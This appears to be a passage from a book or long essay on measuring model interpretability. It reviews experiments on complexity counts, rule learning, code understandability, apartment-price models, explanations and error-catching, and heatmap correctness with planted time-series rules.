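A program computes these complexity counts instantly, and everyone who uses the same definition gets the same result. Researchers don't have to recruit participants, choose test applicants, grade free text or allow for lucky guesses. A program can also search thousands of candidate models for the one with the lowest count, which would be impractical if each candidate needed an experiment.

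Two measures of complexity can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant answers up to four questions in one decision tree and is rejected at the first bad answer. In another tree, every applicant answers three questions, and each answer determines the next question. The first tree has five leaves and a depth of 4, while the second has eight leaves and a depth of 3, so the second is more complex by leaves but simpler by depth. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, note that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as easy as one with five, but that a designer can't tell from this whether to remove nodes or shorten the paths. The random forest in Chromik and colleagues' loan study is a more extreme case, with only seven features but 100 trees.

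### The shortest description

Instead of choosing among these counts, we can measure the length of the shortest description that gives the same outputs, so that redundant wording doesn't affect the result. A bank might write "approve if the applicant has a job and a guarantor, or has a job and no guarantor". That rule has four conditions but is equivalent to "approve if the applicant has a job", which has one.

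The psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, used this measure for categories defined by yes-or-no features. He counted literals, where each mention of a feature, with or without "not", is one literal. Here are two possible rules for a bank that looks only at jobs and guarantors:

| Job | Guarantor | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
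| yes | yes | approve | reject |
| yes | no | reject | approve |
| no | yes | reject | approve |
| no | no | reject | reject |

The shortest formulas are:

AND: job and guarantor (2 literals)

exclusive-or: (job and not guarantor) or (not job and guarantor) (4 literals)

The shortest formula for exclusive-or built from "and", "or" and "not" mentions each of the two conditions twice. Suppose a rule accepts applicants who have a job or a guarantor, but not both. A job then helps an applicant who has no guarantor and hurts an applicant who has one. A formula that mentioned the job only once couldn't express this, because having a job could then only ever help applicants or only ever hurt them. The same is true of the guarantor.

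The proof depends on which phrases the language allows. If it allowed "exactly one of", exclusive-or would become "exactly one of job and guarantor", with two literals, and would be as simple as AND. The proof also depends on the choice of features. If the bank's records had a single column for "exactly one form of security", the rule would need only one literal. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this line of research as measuring the complexity of concepts expressed as combinations of simple perceptual features.

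The choice between two general-purpose languages matters less for long descriptions, because adding a fixed-length dictionary is always enough to translate a description from one language to the other. But the rules people read are short, so the dictionary can easily be longer than the rule.

Feldman notes that no practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest description of every formula, so he relied on approximate techniques such as factoring.

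### Learning to recognise amoebas

Feldman tested whether categories are harder to learn when the shortest formulas that define them are longer. His participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. Without being told the rule, they saw all the members and non-members of a species together on one screen for a fixed time. Then the amoebas appeared one by one, and participants said whether each belonged to the species.

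Across 215 participants and 41 types of category, people made more mistakes as the number of literals in the category's shortest formula rose. Feldman also looked at six types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961, in which four of the eight possible combinations of three features belong to the category. He gave their shortest formulas as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matched the order of difficulty found in 1961. The second type is an exclusive-or of two features, and the third feature doesn't matter.

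AND and OR both take two literals, but people learn AND more easily. Feldman's explanation is that people do better when the named group is the smaller one. AND covers one of the four combinations of two features, while OR covers three. The number of literals and this preference together accounted for about half the variation in his results, which is a lot for such a simple theory.

The match with the six classic types is less exact than it looks. With a′ for "not a", the third type contains the amoebas a′b′c′, a′b′c, a′bc′ and ab′c. Feldman's formula for it has six literals:

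a′(b′ or c′) or ab′c

But this one has four:

a′c′ or b′c

The first half covers a′b′c′ and a′bc′, and the second half covers a′b′c and ab′c. So the third type is no more complex than the exclusive-or type, although people in the classic studies found it harder. Feldman's approximate techniques did not find the shorter formula. The figure of one half depends on the same techniques, so it might change somewhat with better minimisation.

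The classic order of difficulty also depends on what people think the task is. Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that the exclusive-or type was easier than more complex types mainly when the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule. Without that encouragement, many people may go by overall resemblance, and how alike a category's members look depends little on the length of its logical formula.

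Feldman's result still has some support beyond yes-or-no features. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested regular and irregular categories that varied along two dimensions, and found that description length accounted well for how people learned them. Chater (2000), commenting on the original experiment in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far the result would extend to other concepts or to learning in general. Feldman's participants were in roughly the position of someone who tries to work out a loan model from past decisions, not someone who has the rules in front of them.

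### Checking meals for aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested people who did have the rules in front of them. Participants saw observations about an alien, a set of rules for what it likes to eat and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. Each question concerned a different alien, so that participants could not use what they knew about food or had learned from earlier questions.

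In one question, it was the weekend and the alien was coughing. The first line of the rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". A participant had to work out that it was windy, find the line for a windy weekend, see that the alien wanted fruit and grains, and check the recommended foods against a list of foods sorted by group. Other participants answered questions with the same logical structure about symptoms and medicines.

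The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the number of terms in the recommended combination (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts such as "windy" (1 to 5) and how often the observations appeared in the rules (1 to 5 times). They also varied whether the rules named a new concept or spelled it out wherever it was needed. They told participants to put accuracy before speed. Of 600 people recruited online, 452 did well enough on practice questions to enter the analysis.

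Lage and colleagues, largely the same team, ran a follow-up in 2019, recruiting 900 people and analyzing data from 367 of them. They kept the checking task and added two others. In the forward simulation task, participants chose a suitable meal themselves. In the counterfactual task, one observation changed and participants had to say whether the change affected the alien's satisfaction with the meal.

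#### Time

People generally took longer to answer when the rules were more complex. The table gives the estimated extra seconds for correct answers only, with a range where the food and medicine results differed.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| one more term in the recommended combination | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
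| one more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| naming the new concepts | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| one more repetition of the observations | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

In the 2018 experiment on food, each extra line added about 3.8 seconds, so going from two lines to ten added about 30 seconds. New concepts added more time than lines did in both years. Repetition had little effect, and in 2019 its effect was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers had worked on making the lines of a rule set overlap less, which reduces repetition. Reducing the number of new concepts would probably have saved people more time.

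The seconds themselves do not transfer from one experiment to another. An extra line took about three times as long in 2018 as in 2019, although the rules and the participants were very similar. In 2019 the effects of extra lines and terms were also statistically significant for only one of the two subjects. (Lage and colleagues name food in their text, but their table of results has medicine.)

#### Accuracy

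Complexity had far less effect on the number of mistakes. In the 2018 study, only two of ten tests on accuracy gave a p-value below 0.001. Both were for the questions about medicine, where people made more mistakes when the rule set had more lines but fewer when it had more new concepts. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The task affected accuracy more than the rules did. In the 2019 experiments on size, the number of lines in a rule set had no visible effect on accuracy, but the odds of a right answer were only about a fifth as high for counterfactual questions as for forward simulation.

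Both papers suggest that participants stayed accurate by slowing down, as the instructions encouraged. Pilot studies support this, because accuracy was much lower when participants had to answer quickly or within a time limit. Feldman's participants could study each screen only for a fixed time, which may be one reason complexity did affect their accuracy.

The choice of participants probably also kept accuracy high. In 2019, more than half of the recruits failed the practice questions and were excluded from the analysis. Many may have been rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too hard to follow, and complexity could have affected this second group most.

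#### Satisfaction

After each question, participants rated how easy the rules were to use. In 2018, each extra line lowered the rating by 0.17 to 0.19 on a ten-point scale, so rules with ten lines scored about 1.4 points lower than rules with two. In 2019, participants used a five-point scale of difficulty and rated ten-line rules about 0.4 points harder than two-line rules. New concepts also made the 2019 rules seem harder.

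These ratings followed the response times quite closely, which could suggest that people's preferences are a good guide to what they can use. But Lage and colleagues note that participants worked for a fixed payment, so a slow question lowered their hourly pay, which could also explain the pattern.

People may prefer longer rules when they judge them without applying them, even though people generally prefer simple explanations. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), participants compared pairs of rules that a program had learned from data and said which was more plausible. They tended to choose the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or quality of living.

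#### Why names did not help

Participants were slower when the rules defined "windy" in a line of its own than when the rules repeated "checking the news or coughing". Both teams had expected named concepts to save time, because a name makes the other lines shorter. Programmers and mathematicians rely on names for this reason. Participants also seemed to like the named version less, though in 2018 the evidence for this difference was weak after correction for the number of tests.

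When the rules used a name such as "windy", participants had to find two lines and combine them, whereas without the name they could find the answer in a single long line. Participants also saw each set of rules only once, so they had no chance to learn what the name meant and stop looking it up, as a clerk who used the same rules every day would.

The names may also have been badly chosen. Lage and colleagues recall George Miller's point that people remember CIAFBINSA more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA. That works for readers who already know the agencies, but readers have to ignore what "windy" means to accept that a coughing alien makes the weather windy. Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable concepts sometimes made simulation faster, so it would be premature to tell designers to avoid names. A loan model with a concept called "existing customer"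 might well be easier to follow than one that repeats the definition, and counting lines or terms will not show whether a name is good.

The counts also don't reflect layout. In pilot studies, the researchers changed the colours, wrote the rules as paragraphs, and put the conclusion before the condition. These changes affected time and accuracy, even though the logic, and so the length of its shortest description, stayed the same.

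### Program code

Programmers spend much of their time reading other people's code, so they have a practical use for a complexity count that works. The best-known one, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 metrics with people's understanding of 50 pieces of Java code. Most of the metrics describe the code, but some describe its documentation or the reader's experience.

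The participants, mostly students, each received up to eight pieces of code. They could look things up online, as programmers normally do. With the code hidden, they answered three verification questions about each piece, such as what an abbreviation stood for or why the code used an outside component. Participants who said they couldn't understand a piece scored zero.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 73 metrics, and 51 of them had little or no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were only 0.16 in size. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares pairs much as gamma does, so a value of 0.16 means that the metric puts about 58 of every 100 pairs in the right order if there are no ties. One of the two correlations of that size was in the opposite direction from what was expected, because people understood textually coherent code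 slightly less well.

Combining metrics helped a little. A simple statistical model's predictions correlated at 0.35 with people's scores on the questions. The best model for classifying evaluations as "understood" or "not understood" was still wrong about a third of the time.

Scalabrino and colleagues illustrate one reason with four lines of code that fetch a website's cookies and pass them on. Although the lines are short and the names make sense, a programmer who has never used the library they rely on cannot know whether the command for fetching cookies might return nothing or cause an error. The code's complexity is the same for her as for someone who uses the library every week.

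They also found that scores varied about as much between people reading the same code (average variance 0.13) as between pieces of code read by the same person (0.12). Some of both must be chance, since the test had only three questions, but a count that is the same for every reader cannot predict any of the differences between readers. Experience with Java did not predict those differences well either, with a correlation of only 0.13.

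The researchers excluded very short and very long pieces, which probably weakened the correlations, since very short pieces are usually easier than very long ones. The study therefore shows only that the metrics are poor at distinguishing between pieces of roughly similar length.

#### Averages over many readers

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, got a more encouraging result with a newer metric. Cognitive Complexity adds a point for each break in the code's linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, and further points when one sits inside another. In their example, it ranks the difficulty of two pieces of code in the opposite order from cyclomatic complexity. A loop with a condition inside it scores 2 on cyclomatic complexity and 3 on Cognitive Complexity, while a choice between several listed cases scores 3 on cyclomatic complexity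 and 1 on Cognitive Complexity.

They combined data from ten earlier studies, including that of Scalabrino and colleagues, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations:

| Measure of understanding | Correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| time | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| correctness | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| rating (higher means easier) | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

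Complex code takes longer and seems harder, but people do not make many more mistakes with it, which is much the same pattern as in the experiments with aliens. Muñoz Barón and colleagues give the same likely explanation, that readers make up for the difficulty by spending more time.

The correlations of 0.54 and 0.16 are not directly comparable. Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each piece of code over everyone who had read it, which removes most of the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues kept each person's result separate. The two teams also reported correlations on different scales, and 0.16 would be about 0.25 on the later study's scale. A better metric may explain part of the remaining gap. But a metric can predict fairly well how long a piece of code takes people on average and still be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular person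 will understand it.

Even an average link between complexity and understanding may not hold for other groups. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* gave bachelor's students the same code that master's students had read in an earlier study, and did not find the link between code metrics and understanding that the earlier study had found.

Whether complexity predicts understanding also depends on the kind of question people are asked. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe Kasto and Whalley's analysis of a first-year programming exam, in which cyclomatic complexity was related to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not significantly to how well they explained in plain English what a program does. Working out the output takes more steps when a program has more branches. Explaining the program requires seeing its purpose, which can be obscure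 even when there are few branches.

### What a bank could do with a count

Suppose a bank has two versions of its lending rules, one with four lines and one with ten, and clerks apply them from a printed sheet. The longer version will probably take them more time on average, especially if it also defines more new concepts. Without time pressure, they may make hardly any more mistakes with it. Clerks who have a queue at the counter, or who have to infer the rules from past decisions, will probably make more mistakes with the longer version. The bank could not use the number of lines to predict which clerks will struggle, or whether any of them could explain the rules to a customer. It also could not use that number to predict whether someone would estimate a price better from two features than from eight, because that is a different task from applying yes-or-no rules.

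A complexity count is most likely to mislead when the bank tries to minimise it. If the bank left the exception for long-standing customers with a missed payment off the sheet, the rules would be shorter, and clerks would apply them faster and find them easier. But clerks would also give the wrong answer for every customer who qualifies only under that exception, and a test that checked their answers against the printed rules would mark those answers correct.

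## Apartment prices: predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person who can predict a model's output may still not notice when the model makes a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities with models that estimate apartment prices. They ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

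### A price model and its weak spot

The simplest model in the experiments uses two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts

350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000

The apartment had sold for $925,000. This kind of model is called a linear regression. A fitting procedure chooses its multipliers, or coefficients, to match past sales. This one accounted for 82% of the variation in apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

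The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet, for which the model predicts

1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

Nobody would be likely to pay that much for three bathrooms squeezed into so little space. The researchers wanted to see who would notice.

Participants saw one of four versions of the model. It used either two features or eight, and it was either "clear", with its coefficients shown, or a "black box", with only the prediction shown. The eight-feature version used the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area as the two-feature version and added small adjustments for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both versions gave the same prediction when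 rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the groups differed only in what they learned about the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then they saw twelve new apartments, the last two of which were unusual. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

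Suppose Anna guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million for the 925-square-foot apartment. The model predicts $1.0 million, and Anna then gives her own estimate of the price, $900,000. Her simulation error is $200,000, and her deviation from the model is $100,000. A small deviation is usually sensible on ordinary apartments, because the model is more accurate than most people, but on the apartment with three bathrooms it means she has accepted a large mistake by the model.

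### Good predictions, poor corrections

| Version of the model | Average simulation error | Average deviation, ordinary apartments | Average own estimate, three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| two features, clear | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| eight features, clear | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

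As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the output of the clear model with two features. Those who saw eight coefficients made the largest errors. Someone who gave the same figure for all ten ordinary apartments would have been off by at least $390,000 on average. Even the black-box groups did much better than that, perhaps partly because people know that bigger apartments cost more. People who saw the two-feature formula could have worked out the predictions almost exactly with a calculator, but their average error was $132,000, which suggests that many of them didn't do the arithmetic.

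Understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected the group with the clear two-feature model to deviate less from its predictions on ordinary apartments than the group with the eight-feature black box, but they found no significant difference. People with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, depending on the version, compared with $331,000 for people without one. Copying the model's predictions would have reduced the average error to roughly $170,000.

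For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its mistaken estimate of $1.5 million than people with a black box did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite. The clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict, and its users corrected its mistake least. Users of the eight-feature black box predicted its estimates much less well but lowered the price most. On ordinary apartments they deviated from the model's estimates no more than others did, so they were not just more distrustful in general.

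People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at predicting but did not correct the mistake best, so there is no simple trade-off here between predicting a model and correcting it. The averages compare groups, so they also cannot show whether the better predictors within a group caught fewer mistakes.

The researchers invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no sale price. The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The groups' deviations from the model did not differ significantly, yet people with a clear model were further from the actual sale price. The two measures probably gave different results because deviation ignores direction. Someone who sees a prediction of $1.2 million and answers $1.4 million deviates as much as someone who answers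 $1.0 million, but only the second person has moved closer to the sale price. People without a model estimated this apartment's price better than any of the groups that had one.

### Was it information overload?

A second experiment with 750 people divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same. Average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms ranged from $146,000 with the clear two-feature model to $122,000 with the eight-feature black box.

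In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

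If Anna first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.0 million and settles on $900,000, her weight of advice is 0.5. The average was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, again without a significant difference. Taken together, the clear models got somewhat more weight than the black boxes. But in the first experiment, people with clear models followed them slightly less on ordinary apartments, so showing the formula seems to have no consistent effect on how closely people follow a model.

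In the third experiment, people with a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people with a black box. One of the researchers' two possible explanations was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess about the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who had predicted the model well saw a figure near $1.5 million, whereas people with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants saw their own first estimate of the price instead.

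The other idea was information overload. People who are busy with coefficients may overlook the three bathrooms, but participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment before they saw the model.

If anchoring was the cause, testing people on predicting the model and then on catching its mistakes had partly created the conflict between the two abilities. So in the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its predictions. Half of them also saw a message when an apartment was a possible outlier. This experiment included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

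| Average estimate | Clear | Black box | Clear, with message | Black box, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.52 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.14 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the clear model still gave estimates about $110,000 higher than people with the black-box model, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain the difference. With the message, the two groups' estimates no longer differed significantly. The researchers take this as support for information overload.

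This result is consistent with overload, but the message both drew attention to the apartment and hinted that the model's price might be wrong. Seeing the formula may have given people a reason to accept $1.5 million, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to over a million, and the hint would have weakened that reason. Overload also suggests that eight coefficients should do more harm than two. But in the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model lowered the price more than people with the clear two-feature model. Anchoring may account for that, because the eight-feature group's guesses about the model were poorer. A better test would show some black-box users a panel with as many irrelevant numbers as there are numbers in the formula. If they also missed the extra bathrooms, overload would be a much more convincing explanation.

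### Correct answers, the model's answers and its errors

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person can know: the correct answers, the model's answers, and where the two differ. For a loan model, these would be whether an applicant will repay, whether the model approves the loan, and whether that decision is a mistake. The distinction helps explain why a person can be good at predicting a model but bad at catching its mistakes, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments, and every quantitative test of people's behaviour they knew of measured at least one of these three kinds of knowledge.

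The apartment experiments measured all three. Guesses about the model's predictions show what people know about its answers, their own estimates show what they know about real prices, and their response to the extra bathrooms shows what they know about its errors. (Chen and colleagues write about models that sort cases into classes, but the distinction works for prices too.)

When there are only two possible answers, any two of the following determine the third: the model's answer, the correct answer, and whether the model is right. If the model approves Carl's loan and Anna knows that is wrong, she also knows that the correct answer is to reject it. But if she knows every decision the model makes and has no idea who repays loans, she cannot identify its mistakes.

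Chen and colleagues argue that explanations alone cannot fill this gap:

1. A program computes a typical explanation, such as a feature attribution, from the model and the input.
2. The explanation therefore carries information about the model, and can help a person predict an answer she has not yet seen.
3. It contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the model already has. Once she has seen the model's answer, the explanation cannot tell her whether it is right.
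4. A person who knows nothing about the subject should therefore always follow the model, and the two together cannot do better than the model alone.

Their example is an alien who does not understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model has classified as sport. The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but cannot tell whether the association is correct.

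The alien lacks what Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuition, which includes any knowledge or expectation about the subject, right or wrong. Readers with this intuition can notice when a model uses an irrelevant feature, or uses a relevant one the wrong way, for instance by treating more education as a sign that someone will commit another crime.

The price formula could have worked like this. It shows that the model adds $350,000 for a bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, and anyone who has looked for a home could see the problem with that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula this way to design the apartment with three bathrooms. So the framework explains why participants could know the model's answers without knowing its errors, but not why the formula made them worse at correcting the errors. Chen and colleagues assume that readers use all the information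 they get rationally, which the participants probably didn't do.

### How far the argument holds

One assumption is that the explanation comes from the model alone. A bank can easily add other information, and Chen and colleagues recommend doing so. For example, the bank could tell Anna that the model has been right in 90% of the cases where a certain feature was decisive. This would tell her something about the model's errors even if she knew nothing about lending.

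The proof also assumes the reader has the whole model, whereas Anna may see only one answer at a time. Suppose the loan model also reports its confidence, which Chen and colleagues count as a kind of explanation. It decides 100 applications with 99% confidence and another 100 with 55%. If these figures are accurate, about one decision in the first group and 45 in the second will be wrong. Anna could send the second group to a colleague, who would then see about 45 of the 46 mistakes. The model's decision would still be her best guess for each individual applicant. The claim about correct answers therefore still holds, but the claim about errors seems too strong for a reader who does not have the whole model.

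The word "intuition" is also so broad that whenever an explanation helps people catch errors, a researcher can say afterwards that those people must have had the right intuitions. The argument is more useful when researchers state in advance which intuitions they expect to matter.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a model's prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't use most of what they already knew about age, education and income. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest.

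Of those who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91% of predictions that fitted these beliefs when the explanation highlighted education, and with 84% when it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed 22% to 25% of the time. The explanation affected their agreement, but much less than whether they already found the prediction plausible.

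The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems. They made up the profiles, so there were no real incomes to check answers against. The experiment shows that intuitions affect whether people agree with a model, but not that they help people catch its errors. People who agree more readily when an explanation fits their beliefs will also accept more mistakes if those beliefs are wrong.

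### Do prediction tests carry over to decisions?

Researchers often use prediction tests to find out which explanations will help people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether prediction tasks and decision tasks give the same result. Participants saw photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of four meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

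One group of 183 people predicted the system's answers. In a separate experiment with 102 people, 65 saw its answers with explanations before making their own decisions. The other 37 had either no explanations or no AI system.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding when the system was right: correct | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding when the system was wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |
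| Predicting: share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Deciding: share who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

People's performance in the prediction task did not differ between the explanations. In the decision task, people rejected wrong answers more often when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredients, yet they trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

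Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and rely on the system's answer. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, researchers may learn little from think-aloud studies about how people behave when they aren't thinking aloud.

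The results of the two tasks differ less than the paper's title suggests. In the decision task, too, overall accuracy did not differ between the explanations. It differed only when the system was wrong. The prediction task was also a rather poor test. Participants saw the true fat content of each meal, and the system was right 75% of the time, so anyone who repeated the truth would have matched the system's answer about 75% of the time. Participants averaged 64%. If people do worse than they would by ignoring the explanations, the test may not be able to show which explanation is better. The study is good evidence that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not that such tests usually do.

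It also shows how intuition can help people who cannot answer the main question. Without the AI system, participants were right 46% of the time, no better than chance, but they could recognise food. In one case, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of similar meals made the mistake obvious even to someone who didn't know how much fat is in a churro. Even so, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time overall, about as often as the system alone.

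Researchers still use prediction tests but make more modest claims about the results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that success on such a test may not carry over to decisions people make with a model. It treats prediction as a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations are unlikely to improve real decisions if they don't help people predict a model in a controlled task where they can't rely on prior knowledge.

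That requirement is reasonable for explanations meant to teach people how a model works, but riskier for choosing explanations to help people catch its mistakes. The photographs of similar meals helped because participants could recognise food, and a task that excludes such knowledge would remove that benefit. A bank that wants reviewers to catch bad loan decisions should therefore also test them on past applications where it knows the model was wrong. It should include others where the model was right, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting all the model's decisions.

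## A planted rule in time series: predicting a model without stating its rule

Participants already have some knowledge of apartment prices or churros, so a researcher who uses them in an experiment cannot easily tell how much people learned from an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and three colleagues avoided this problem by asking 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves that had no meaning. The researchers had planted a simple rule in the curves, so they could also check whether people who predicted well could state it. About half of the good predictors could not state the rule, even with the best explanations.

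### Correctness scores and photographs of foxes

The main purpose of the experiment was to test whether heatmaps with higher correctness scores also help people more, as developers tend to assume. Developers often use these scores to compare heatmap methods, and computing them takes no participants. One popular procedure deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important, a few at a time, and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap marked the right pixels.

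In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption with six heatmap methods and three image tasks. Participants studied photographs with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without heatmaps. In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background rather than the animal. After 15 training pictures, people who had seen heatmaps from the best method predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. In another task, where the model often confused two species of fox, no method helped. Methods with higher correctness scores did not help people more and, if anything, helped them less.

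Colin and colleagues suspect that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. It can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape or colour matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes.

The six methods' heatmaps also differed in how detailed and cluttered they were, so Baer and colleagues argue that such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of correctness. They instead made their own heatmaps, which differed only in correctness.

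### Hiding a peak in a random curve

Each curve had 200 points and was the sum of two parts:

curve = random walk + planted peak (class A) or planted valley (class B)

A random walk moves up or down by chance at every point. The step size was 0.15, so over 30 points the curve would typically drift by about 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8. The planted peak or valley was 30 points wide and had a height or depth of 1. Participants therefore saw a jagged line with several bumps of similar size and could not tell by eye which one had been planted. The axes had no labels, so participants also could not use what they knew about sales figures, heartbeats or any other subject.

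The heatmap highlighted the planted part. It coloured peaks and valleys the same way, and both could appear anywhere along the curve, so neither the colour nor the position of the highlight revealed the class. To predict the class, a participant had to judge whether the curve bulged upwards or downwards in the highlighted part.

The researchers' program assigned each curve its class when it created the curve. No AI was involved, although participants thought they were predicting an AI's decisions. With a trained neural network, nobody knows for certain which part of the input determined the output, so researchers can only estimate how correct a heatmap is, and different estimates may disagree. In this study, the researchers knew which part of each curve determined its class, so they could set a heatmap's correctness to an exact level. They could also mark every prediction as right or wrong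 and compare participants' descriptions of the rule with the actual rule.

The researchers made a heatmap less correct by moving the highlighted stretch left or right at random. The stretch was off by 4.5 points at 85% correctness, 9 at 70% and 13.5 at 55%. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level so that all the heatmaps looked equally realistic.

All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and did the study online. Each saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They first predicted the classes of 20 training curves and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test. Since half of the curves belonged to each class, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on average.

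| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The 51 people with fully correct heatmaps fell into two clusters, one that predicted well and one near chance. Twenty-three of them scored at least 0.8, or 16 right answers out of 20. Someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 0.75. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classes, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

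More than half of the people given perfect heatmaps still scored below 0.8, and Baer and colleagues cannot say why. Part of the reason may be the one Colin and colleagues gave for the foxes. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where the planted part was, so participants had to discover for themselves that its direction mattered.

### Testing for a difference and for its absence

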